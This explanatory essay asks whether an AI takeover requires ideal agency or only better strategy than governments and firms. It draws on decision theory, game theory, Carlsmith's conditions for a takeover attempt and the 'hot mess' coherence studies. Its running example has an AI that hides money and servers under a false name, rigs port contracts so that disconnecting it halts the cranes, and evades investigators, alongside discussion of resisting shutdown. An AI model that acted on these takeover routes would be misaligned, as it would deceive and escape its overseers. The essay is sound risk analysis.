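# Does AI takeover require ideal agency, or only better strategy than human institutions?

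## Takeover as a contest with governments, firms and militaries

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the future against the will of human institutions, which can no longer reverse it. Human institutions here are organisations that decide and act as a body, such as governments, firms and militaries. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that Yann LeCun has called existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, take it seriously. The institutions opposing an AI would not be ideally rational agents that never work against themselves, and the AI might not be one either, though arguments about takeover often picture it that way.

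Suppose an AI system that manages a shipping company's accounts starts moving money and computing power out of its owners' reach. It is capable but erratic. On Monday it rents servers under a false name, then on Thursday, while busy with a different task, it lists them in an accurate expense report. The government investigating it is also erratic. Its cybersecurity agency orders the hosting firm to disconnect the servers, its trade ministry gets the order suspended to keep the ports running, and the cabinet reinstates the order a week later. Could the AI still win, and how much better than the government would it need to be?

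### What would count as winning

Bales defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This definition excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI gradually makes the world too complex for people to understand or steer.

Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. Takeover as defined above is closest to disenfranchisement, with the added conditions that institutions oppose the loss and cannot undo it. By this definition, an AI that steals a billion dollars, or that holds a city's power grid for a month before engineers regain control, has done great harm but has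 not taken over. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

### Ideal agency and the price of inconsistency

Ideal agency means choosing always as if maximising one fixed utility function over the long run, with no exploitable inconsistency. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

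expected utility of X = Σ (probability of outcome o under X) × (utility of o)

Under Expected Utility Theory, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) asks whether rationality requires this.

No physical system is an ideal agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the necessary computation is intractable, so every real goal-seeking system, including people, is at best a "pseudo-agent". Real systems still differ in coherence, meaning how far their choices serve one consistent set of goals without undercutting each other. In a 2023 essay, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein coined "supercoherence" for much greater coherence than any human or human institution shows.

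Inconsistency matters in a contest because an opponent can sometimes exploit it. In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a candidate for a university job considers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the small loss of pay. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to outweigh the prestige. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

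Looking ahead defeats this version of the trick. A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can see that, once holding B, they will pay to return to A. Accepting B therefore amounts to buying A back at a price, which is worse than C, and so the candidate takes C and stops. But Gustafsson shows that a different sequence catches even this candidate:

1. The dean first offers to settle on contract A for a small fee.
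2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for nothing.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C for nothing. A third refusal leaves the candidate with A, free of charge.

The candidate reasons backwards from the last step. There, C would beat A, so refusing B means ending up with C. B beats C, so refusing to pay the fee means ending up with B. A with a small fee beats B, so the candidate pays at once for contract A, which the candidate could have had for free by refusing all three times.

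To exploit a candidate with muddled preferences, the dean has to know those preferences and control the order of the offers. Likewise, an AI with circular preferences loses nothing to a government that never notices they are circular, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Gustafsson notes that losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality, so the argument assumes a victim who knows the whole set-up in advance. Outside philosophy, irrational preferences and ignorance usually occur together, but a government whose preferences are rational can still lose to an AI through ignorance alone.

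### Trying to take control and succeeding

Discussions of AI risk often merge the question of whether an AI would try to take control with the question of whether it would succeed. Grace separates them in setting out the standard case for AI risk, covering the AI's goals in the earlier steps and its ability to take control from humans in the last. Ideal agency bears most directly on the goals. An agent that consistently maximises some function of the world has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, whereas a less coherent system may pursue a goal in many situations and still pass up an effective opportunity to advance it.

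Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what a rational attempt would require, including enough coherence for the AI to carry out its own plan, and then treats the attempt as a gamble. Leaving aside any reluctance about the means, the gamble has a simple form. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt, B the value of its best peaceful alternative and p the chance of success. The attempt is worthwhile when

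pS + (1 − p)F > B.

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100 (S), a failed attempt at 0 (F) and not trying at 60 (B), it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. An AI that overestimates its chances may try when the real figure is lower, and lose.

Carlsmith objects that the classic arguments, especially those of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, rely on an AI powerful enough to take over very easily and by many routes. That puts p close to 1 before the analysis starts. If takeover is harder, the AI's incentives are far less clear. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that it is not obvious how much advantage a superintelligent AI would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans, some of which might be on the human side. Bales likewise expects people to use whatever AI they still control, and perhaps to form alliances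 with some AI systems against others.

The main subject here is p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and in particular how much of it depends on strategy.

### Four kinds of strategic edge

A strategic edge is an advantage over an opponent in consistency, speed, coordination or foresight, rather than in resources such as money, hardware, territory or soldiers. The shipping case can illustrate all four strategic advantages.

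The AI has an edge in consistency if it stops undermining its own plan by filing honest expense reports, while the cabinet keeps reversing its own orders. It has an edge in speed if it can copy its files to a new host in four minutes and a court needs two days to issue a warrant. It has an edge in coordination if forty copies of it at forty companies follow one plan while the police forces of two countries fail to share their evidence. It has an edge in foresight if, months before anyone grew suspicious, it arranged the port's contracts so that disconnecting it would halt the cranes.

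None of these advantages comes automatically with intelligence. On coordination, for instance, Bales says that cooperation between AI systems depends on whether they can do the reasoning it requires, whether humans can offer them a better bargain, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. The AI also won't have every advantage. A ministry that has planned for sabotage of its ports for thirty years may foresee threats to them better than a system that has managed their accounts for a few months.

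### How consistent people make an inconsistent government

A group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent, as the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785, so the cabinet may have reversed itself without any minister being confused. Suppose three ministers must choose between disconnecting the AI, negotiating with the company that runs it, and monitoring it in secret.

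| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interior | Disconnect | Negotiate | Monitor |
| Trade | Negotiate | Monitor | Disconnect |
| Defence | Monitor | Disconnect | Negotiate |

Interior and Defence prefer disconnecting to negotiating, Interior and Trade prefer negotiating to monitoring, and Trade and Defence prefer monitoring to disconnecting. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, as the job candidate's did, although each minister's own ranking is consistent. Whatever the cabinet decides, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative, and whoever sets the order of the votes can exploit this.

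A better voting rule does not fully remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. With two or more people and three or more options, no method of combining their rankings into a collective ranking satisfies five conditions that all seem reasonable. One condition is that no single person dictates the result. Another is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. The Borda count, which awards points by position, avoids Condorcet's circle but violates the latter condition.

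The theorem shows that trouble is possible, but not how often it occurs or how much it weakens real institutions. Majority cycles are rare in recorded elections. Condorcet also proved that if each member of a jury is more likely right than wrong on a question of fact, and the members judge independently, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. An institution may therefore be good at working out what an AI is doing but bad at deciding how to respond.

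### The contest in miniature

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, has a standard vocabulary for such contests. Its simplest example of pure conflict is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ (Shoham and Leyton-Brown 2009, *Multiagent Systems*). The same game fits a government with a single inspection team and an AI that has hidden stolen files at one of two data centres. The government's payoff comes first in each cell.

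| | AI hides files in North | AI hides files in South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Government inspects North** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Government inspects South** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. If the AI hides its files in North, the government's best response is to inspect North. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would have done better at the other site.

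The players can do better by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. If each picks North half the time, neither can gain by changing, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare it to a penalty kick in football, where a kicker who always shoots left invites the goalkeeper to dive left.

A player's security level is the payoff that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Without random choices, the government's security level here is −1, since an AI that foresees the inspection will hide its files at the other site. If the government instead inspects North with probability q, its average payoff is 2q − 1 when the files are in North and 1 − 2q when they are in South. The lower of these is highest at q = ½, where both are 0, so choosing at random raises the security level to 0. UC Santa Barbara's *Game Theory Lecture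 #9* states the general result, the minimax theorem, for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs. When both players may choose at random, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can limit that player.

An AI can exploit even small lapses in this game. Suppose the government inspects North 60 per cent of the time out of habit. If the AI notices and always uses South, it wins 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, for an average gain of 0.2 a round. It can do this with a tally of past inspections and doesn't need highly consistent goals. But always using South makes the AI predictable, and a government that notices will win every round. A government that chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent. Better strategy therefore helps in matching pennies only when the other side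 departs from its safest strategy.

Other games favor one player from the start. The lecture gives one in which the row player receives 3 or 0 from the top row and 1 or 2 from the bottom row, depending on the column player's choice. By playing the top row a quarter of the time, the row player secures an average of 1.5 per round, which the column player loses even with perfect play. Skill cannot overcome this disadvantage in the payoffs, and in a real conflict the payoffs depend in large part on what each side owns.

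Zero-sum games also leave out outcomes that are better or worse for both sides. Bales observes that war can harm even the victor, and that an AI that wants human labour or wants to be left alone might do better by trading with people than by fighting them. The zero-sum model fits best when both sides want final control, which only one can have.

### Three positions

One view, with its main argument from Sohl-Dickstein, is that a takeover would require an AI far more coherent than any person or institution. A second view is that the AI need only outdo the institutions it faces. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI risk, sets the threshold at being better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination. A third view is that better strategy fails without resources, and that human institutions start with nearly all of them.

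## The view that only an unusually coherent AI could take over

An AI that tried to seize control of the future would need to spend a long time gathering money and computing power, hiding what it was doing, and persisting after governments began to resist. Its many copies would have to keep pursuing the same goal throughout. The AI at the shipping company fails within a week because its Thursday expense report reveals the servers it rented on Monday. According to the view that takeover requires unusual coherence, most real AI systems would fail in a similar way, and many would never try.

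### Systems that pursue a goal only some of the time

On this view, many AI systems would never attempt a takeover because they would be what Grace calls pseudo-agents, which push toward a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it. For example, systems with very different levels of ambition could all keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also controls the windows. A government would have reason to fear only a far more extreme system, one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to control the room's temperature.

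A system can be useful while being much less like a maximiser than people are. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents, and gives the example of a machine that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The machine might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for new ways to do it, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent. Far more capable systems could have similar limits. An AI whose job is to make Walmart profitable might forecast markets and draw up strategy, yet never build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because its makers designed it to behave differently.

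People usually reply that incoherent systems will not stay incoherent. A system that keeps losing money through circular preferences, like the job candidate with the three contracts, has a reason to repair them, and companies will pay for AI that pursues goals effectively. Grace accepts that these pressures exist but questions how strong they are and where they lead. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, while valuing bananas the same as oranges and oranges the same as pears. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't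 know.

Customers may also prefer a less single-minded system if a strong maximiser does great damage whenever its goal differs slightly from theirs. Grace compares them to employers who would rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

If a true utility maximiser would cause a disaster and a rock would not, the level of goal-directedness needed for disaster lies somewhere between them. Grace points out that the position of this threshold is an empirical matter, as is the speed at which any given system would move toward it. Without those two facts, knowing that there is some pressure toward coherence isn't enough to predict whether disaster will follow within a particular time. This uncertainty only partly supports the view that takeover needs unusual coherence, because the threshold could also be low. Grace remarks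 that humans may not be very far along the range, yet already resemble utility maximisers enough to be alarming.

### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, sets a high threshold of coherence for AI takeover. In the standard story of AI risk, researchers build machines far more intelligent than any person and extremely effective at pursuing their goals, and a slightly wrong goal leads the machines to overthrow governments as a step toward achieving it. Sohl-Dickstein objects that this story assumes supercoherence, in which everything a machine does serves one goal. A machine could be brilliant at solving problems without being this coherent, just as people constantly sabotage their own plans. Making every action serve a single goal is a severe constraint, and Sohl-Dickstein expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows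 more complex. Training a model on a fixed objective doesn't guarantee coherence, since people then use the model in situations where that objective no longer applies.

This reasoning led Sohl-Dickstein to hypothesize that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and to test this with a small survey of 14 acquaintances who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, with one person each covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and human institutions such as corporations and governments. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis, and everyone who ranked the entities received them in a random order.

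Within each category, the entities that one group of raters judged smarter were, on average, judged less coherent by the other group. The raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. They tended to agree about which entities were intelligent, but disagreed widely about which were coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

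Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that an entity might become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An AI with 10 units of capability that applies 80 per cent of them coherently has an effective capability of 8. A later model with 100 units that applies only 30 per cent coherently has an effective capability of 30. A commenter on the essay on the forum LessWrong proposed calling this measure "general competence" and argued that the classic arguments for AI risk still hold if they refer to it instead of intelligence. The commenter added that developers train for general competence because a model that lacked coherence would struggle in the marketplace as well as in a takeover.

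Other commenters doubted that the survey had found a real relationship between intelligence and coherence. People asked to list organisations think of notable ones, and both qualities help an organisation become notable. Suppose there are four organisations, one that is both intelligent and coherent, one that is only intelligent, one that is only coherent, and one that is neither. Across the four, the two qualities are uncorrelated. If nobody thinks of the one that is neither, the remaining three show a correlation of −0.5, although neither quality affects the other.

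This selection effect doesn't explain the results for animals and plants, but there the raters may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree seems coherent because a simple description covers nearly everything it does. One commenter imagined putting it in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree wouldn't pull the lever when it was short of water. A rat might learn to, and its behaviour would be harder to summarise. More intelligent agents also have more ways to go wrong. A person who leaves a window open with the heating on looks disorganised, but a thermostat doesn't, because nobody expects it to close the window.

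The wording of the question may have made this confusion worse, because it covered how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. An organisation can have many complicated goals without working against itself, so it might do badly on the first part and well on the last. In a contest with an AI, self-defeating behaviour matters more than complicated goals. A ministry that runs schools, ports and hospitals has no single aim, but it would lose to the shipping AI only if it undermined its own decisions, like the cabinet that suspended its own order.

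### Measuring how models fail

The survey compared opinions about intelligence and coherence, not the qualities themselves. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for something they could measure. Sohl-Dickstein was on the team, so the paper continues the earlier project rather than independently checking it.

They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and compared its attempts with the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. Variance is a measure of how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. In the simplest version of the calculation,

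error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

In a hypothetical example, two models operate a crane at the shipping company's port. The older model sets containers down 0.4 metres to the left of the mark on average, with some scatter. The newer one is off by about 0.03 metres on average, with less scatter.

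| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Newer model | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 90% |

The newer model's total error is twenty times smaller, and its variance is lower too. Its error-incoherence rose from 20 to 90 per cent only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. The researchers also asked the models about their attitudes to things such as self-preservation and changes to their training objectives.

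The clearest result was that, across all these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check, the researchers compared the longer and shorter halves of repeated attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had substantially higher error-incoherence. The cause is still unclear. A short argument may support only one of the four answers to a question, while a longer one can make several look plausible, whichever model is reasoning.

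When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between its two possible answers on almost every attempt. This example is not typical, because they chose it for being among the most variable in the set. But if an AI's attitude to being switched off changes from one run to the next, its copies are unlikely to organise resistance to shutdown.

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence in the study's Qwen3 models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). On easy MMLU questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty.

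The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models finished closer to that point, and bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to sustain a long sequence of actions toward it. If the same held for powerful AI, a system might acquire a clear aim well before it could pursue it reliably.

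Averaging is a partial remedy. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so a group of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but bias stayed the same. The method works poorly for actions in the world, because an agent often cannot undo a step and try again. An AI could still consult many copies of itself before each step, though this would use more computing power. This would protect it against errors that its copies do not share.

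Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant, becomes distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They make an exception for goals developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more consistently, and bias will come to dominate its errors.

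### What error-incoherence leaves out

The LessWrong user RobertM criticized the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The paper originally called its measure "incoherence", and RobertM argued that this made it easy for readers to confuse a technical ratio with the ordinary meaning of the word. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM saw no reason to conclude that the second model would not pursue harmful goals.

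A software test that a model either passes or fails illustrates the problem. If the model passes in a fraction p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. A model that never passes therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent. If the test were a takeover plan, the model with the higher error-incoherence would be more dangerous because it would succeed more often.

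Deliberate randomness can also look like incoherence. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to choose at random. An AI that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hide its files in North or South is playing matching pennies perfectly, but a measure of variation could count its changing choices as incoherence. The paper's tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have fixed right answers, but it would arise in a contest with a government.

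RobertM also objected that the paper emphasised the wrong results on model size. Its abstract highlighted settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM noted that the smaller models in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it. Their bias did not show that they were pursuing a different goal, so the experiment reveals little about AI systems with goals of their own.

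Hägele and colleagues conceded part of this in the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One of them agreed that the name "incoherence" had caused confusion, suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence". The team also revised its blog post to make clear that the measure is separate from how often a model errs and how consistent its successful attempts are, the two things takeover depends on most.

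In another reply, they still defended their main conclusion, that smarter models attempting longer tasks will make less consistent errors. They called the effect of length extremely robust and the effect of size complex. They also answered the example of the model with tiny errors, arguing that it would be much safer than a model with the same amount of consistent error, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. This is the paper's best argument about takeover. If forty copies of the shipping AI each go wrong in a different way, they do not form a conspiracy. But the argument doesn't cover a bad goal that came from training, which all forty copies would share.

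A commenter who defended the paper also argued that an AI with very general abilities and a fixed wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue that goal and take it every time, so its failures would look alike. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against such an AI existing. The commenter still thought the results should be described as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. That seems fair, since the results come from 2025 models answering questions with known answers.

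### Carrying a plan through

If a takeover depends on a long series of steps, each relying on the ones before, an AI that cannot carry a plan through cannot execute it. None of the objections to the survey or to the name of the measure changes this. The argument is weaker for a takeover in which many AI systems gradually acquire wealth and influence without a common plan, a route that Grace also describes.

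A long plan can require high reliability at each step. Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, the AI has the same probability of completing each one, and any single failure ruins the plan. The plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time if the AI is 99 per cent reliable at each step, and about 90 per cent of the time if it is 99.9 per cent reliable. An AI that seems dependable on any single task may therefore be likely to fail at a plan that requires a hundred of them.

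Even so, this kind of reliability falls well short of ideal agency. An AI can carry out a plan even if it has circular preferences about matters that never arise during the plan and wastes most of its effort, as long as it completes the necessary steps. AI companies are also trying to build this kind of reliability. RobertM observed that they are working hard on systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. Hägele and colleagues answered that the companies are reducing the total amount of error, and are not trying to change how it divides between bias and variance. But an AI's ability to carry out a plan depends on the total.

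Slips aren't always fatal either. If the AI completes each step 99 per cent of the time but notices and repairs nine slips out of ten, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the plan again succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Whether it can repair a slip depends partly on its opponent. The shipping AI's honest expense report does no harm if the AI withdraws it before anyone in the accounts department reads it, but it ruins the plan if an investigator reads it first.

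## The view that outdoing human institutions is enough

A slow opponent gives an erratic AI time to correct its mistakes. Several people who replied to Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made this point more generally. They accepted that future AI might be as disorganised as people, but found little comfort in this because governments and armies are disorganised too. On this view, an AI could take over by outdoing the institutions it faced, however far it fell short of ideal agency.

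### Amoebas and the US Congress

A commenter on LessWrong argued that the essay relied on the unstated premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. To show that this premise is false, the commenter rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas. The amoebas worry that a human whose job is to maximise food production will wipe them out with soap and bleach and cover the Earth in crops. They reassure themselves that humans, being cleverer, are probably too much of a mess to do that.

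Humans kill amoebas all the time, mostly without noticing. A person may be far less coherent than an amoeba, but has so much more power that the amoeba's coherence doesn't protect it. The commenter also mentioned the US Congress, which the survey's raters placed near the bottom for coherence. Congress still passes laws that Sohl-Dickstein has to obey.

The parody refutes the premise, but it is weaker evidence about takeover. Amoebas still live wherever people do, even though people use bleach, and killing some of them by accident falls far short of controlling their future against organised resistance. The commenter also put the difference in power at far more than a millionfold, so the parody is little evidence about what a modest advantage would allow.

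A defender of the coherence view could make the weaker claim that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power suggests. The commenter asked how anyone would measure this, and whether estimates of power already include it. Suppose a firm rates an AI by how many week-long projects it finishes. The rating already reflects the projects the AI failed to finish because it lost track of what it was doing, so a further deduction for incoherence would count those failures twice.

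The LessWrong post *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* imagines giving Congress, or a person picked at random, the power to achieve almost anything. Either would effectively pursue the intermediate aims that help with most goals, despite being a mess, so the post concludes that an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent to do this. This is a good reason to think that a muddled agent might want control, but because the thought experiment grants the power at the start, it is a poor reason to think that such an agent could take control from someone else.

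The same post endorses a suggestion from Lauro Langosco, another critic of the essay, to ask how much a system influences its environment rather than how coherent it is. People are a mess, yet they build helicopters and roads, which would almost never arise by accident. Langosco expects sufficiently general AI to stop making mistakes that humans can exploit, such as failing to notice that its programmer could shut it down, though it might make more mistakes of other kinds. Sohl-Dickstein has accepted part of this case and, according to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, later described losing control of a collection of hot messes as a worryingly plausible risk.

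Part of the dispute may be over what "coherence" means. A commenter on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* proposed two senses. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do much more. A student who half-learns a theorem gets better at mathematics but slightly less coherent in the relative sense, because the theorem doesn't yet connect with anything else the student knows. A takeover requires absolute coherence, and the survey's raters may well have been judging relative coherence.

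### Multiplying intelligence by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's own formula defines effective capability as total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently, and it can also be used to compare two opponents. If a government has 100 units of capability and applies 60 per cent of them coherently, while an AI has 200 units and applies 40 per cent, the AI has more effective capability, 80 units to the government's 60.

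Government: 100 × 0.6 = 60

AI: 200 × 0.4 = 80

The AI is less coherent than the government but still comes out ahead, and the two would be level only if its coherence fell to 30 per cent. In general, an AI with r times the government's capability stays ahead as long as its coherence is more than 1/r of the government's.

Even if smarter agents are less coherent, this would therefore protect the government only if coherence falls proportionally at least as fast as capability rises. The survey can't show whether it does, because its raters ranked the entities without estimating how far apart they were. Sohl-Dickstein left the question open and called for experiments that measure effective capability directly.

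The formula leaves out how an agent wastes its effort. The shipping AI is only slower if it spends 60 per cent of its effort drafting plans it never uses, but it loses if it spends 1 per cent telling the police what it is doing, even though its score is still 198 out of 200. How the waste is spread across copies matters too. An AI may score 80 because every copy is distracted 60 per cent of the time, or because 40 per cent of the copies follow the plan perfectly while the rest do something unrelated. The second AI is more dangerous, provided its other copies don't give it away.

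Mistakes are also more dangerous for the AI than for the cabinet. The cabinet can reverse itself three times and still disconnect the servers, because it acts openly and commands the police. An AI that depends on secrecy may not survive one mistake. If it has a 2 per cent chance of giving itself away each week, it has about a 59 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. An AI that can finish in half the time can therefore be less careful. This holds if the risk comes from weekly audits, but acting faster makes no difference if the risk comes from each action.

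### Efficiency relative to an opponent

Langosco's threshold, the point at which people can no longer exploit an AI's mistakes, resembles a standard that Yudkowsky calls efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to a person, within a given domain, if it never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that the person cannot tell in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. Instrumental efficiency means that the agent always satisfies its own preferences at least as well as it would with the best strategy the person can think of.

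An efficient agent can still be wrong, but not in ways people can predict. A superintelligent AI might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody could say beforehand that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high. Stock markets also make large mistakes, yet anyone who claims to repeatedly foresee 10 per cent monthly moves in the share prices of the biggest American companies is almost certainly mistaken. The same idea applies to choices. When a modern chess program playing an amateur makes what looks like a blunder, the amateur should assume that the move is better than it looks.

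Unlike an ideal agent, an efficient one can have exploitable inconsistencies, as long as its particular opponent couldn't find them. Efficiency is therefore easier to achieve against a weaker opponent.

Even so, being efficient relative to all of humanity requires much more than a modest advantage. The AI would have to match the best idea anyone could offer in every domain, with no predictable lapses. Suppose it outmanoeuvres a government ministry nine times in ten but always moves its money on a Friday. It is not efficient, because the police could exploit that pattern, but it might well win before they notice it.

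A commenter on Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency objected that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting outcomes, but almost none of them require it. The commenter added that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when an AI becomes smarter than people in every way. Someone replying conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs something weaker, but argued that enough raw cognitive power would plausibly produce efficiency.

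Another commenter offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It assumes that a superintelligence never keeps a bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. The superintelligence could then foresee any error that people could foresee, and would already have removed it. The weak point is the assumption that knowing about a bias is enough to remove it, which is often untrue of people.

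### What an attempt requires

Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover attempt are much less demanding. The AI must be able to plan, and its plans must drive its behaviour. It needs adequate execution coherence, meaning it must be consistent enough to carry out a plan. People often lack this, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't go. The AI must also consider takeover among its possible plans, so it has to know enough about the world to see how it could take over and what it would gain. It must care about some outcome that power would help to bring about, and its concern must extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and bring about that outcome. For example, an AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

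Some of these conditions hold whoever the opponent is, and others become easier to meet when the opponent is weak.

| Condition | What the AI needs against any opponent | What depends on the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | It makes plans and acts on them | How good the plans must be |
| Search that includes takeover | It considers taking over | Which routes remain open |
| Concern for outcomes | It wants something that power would help it get | Nothing |
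| Execution coherence | It can follow a plan to some extent | How long the plan is, and which slips are fatal |
| Time horizon | It cares about the future to some extent | How long the opponent can hold out |

An AI that never considers takeover will not attempt one, even against a government about to collapse. But an AI that cares only about what happens by the end of next month could still have reason to attack institutions that would fall in a week. Carlsmith likewise notes that the time horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it can take over and use what it has gained.

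Carlsmith thinks developers will build in most of these qualities on purpose, since a customer who wants an AI to run a company or finish a week-long coding project is asking for planning and persistence. The case is weaker for a long time horizon. The classic arguments often assume that an AI will care about the entire future, but training it to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about only that year. Such an AI has no reason to begin a takeover that would take three years, though it may have one if an advantage in speed cuts that to three months.

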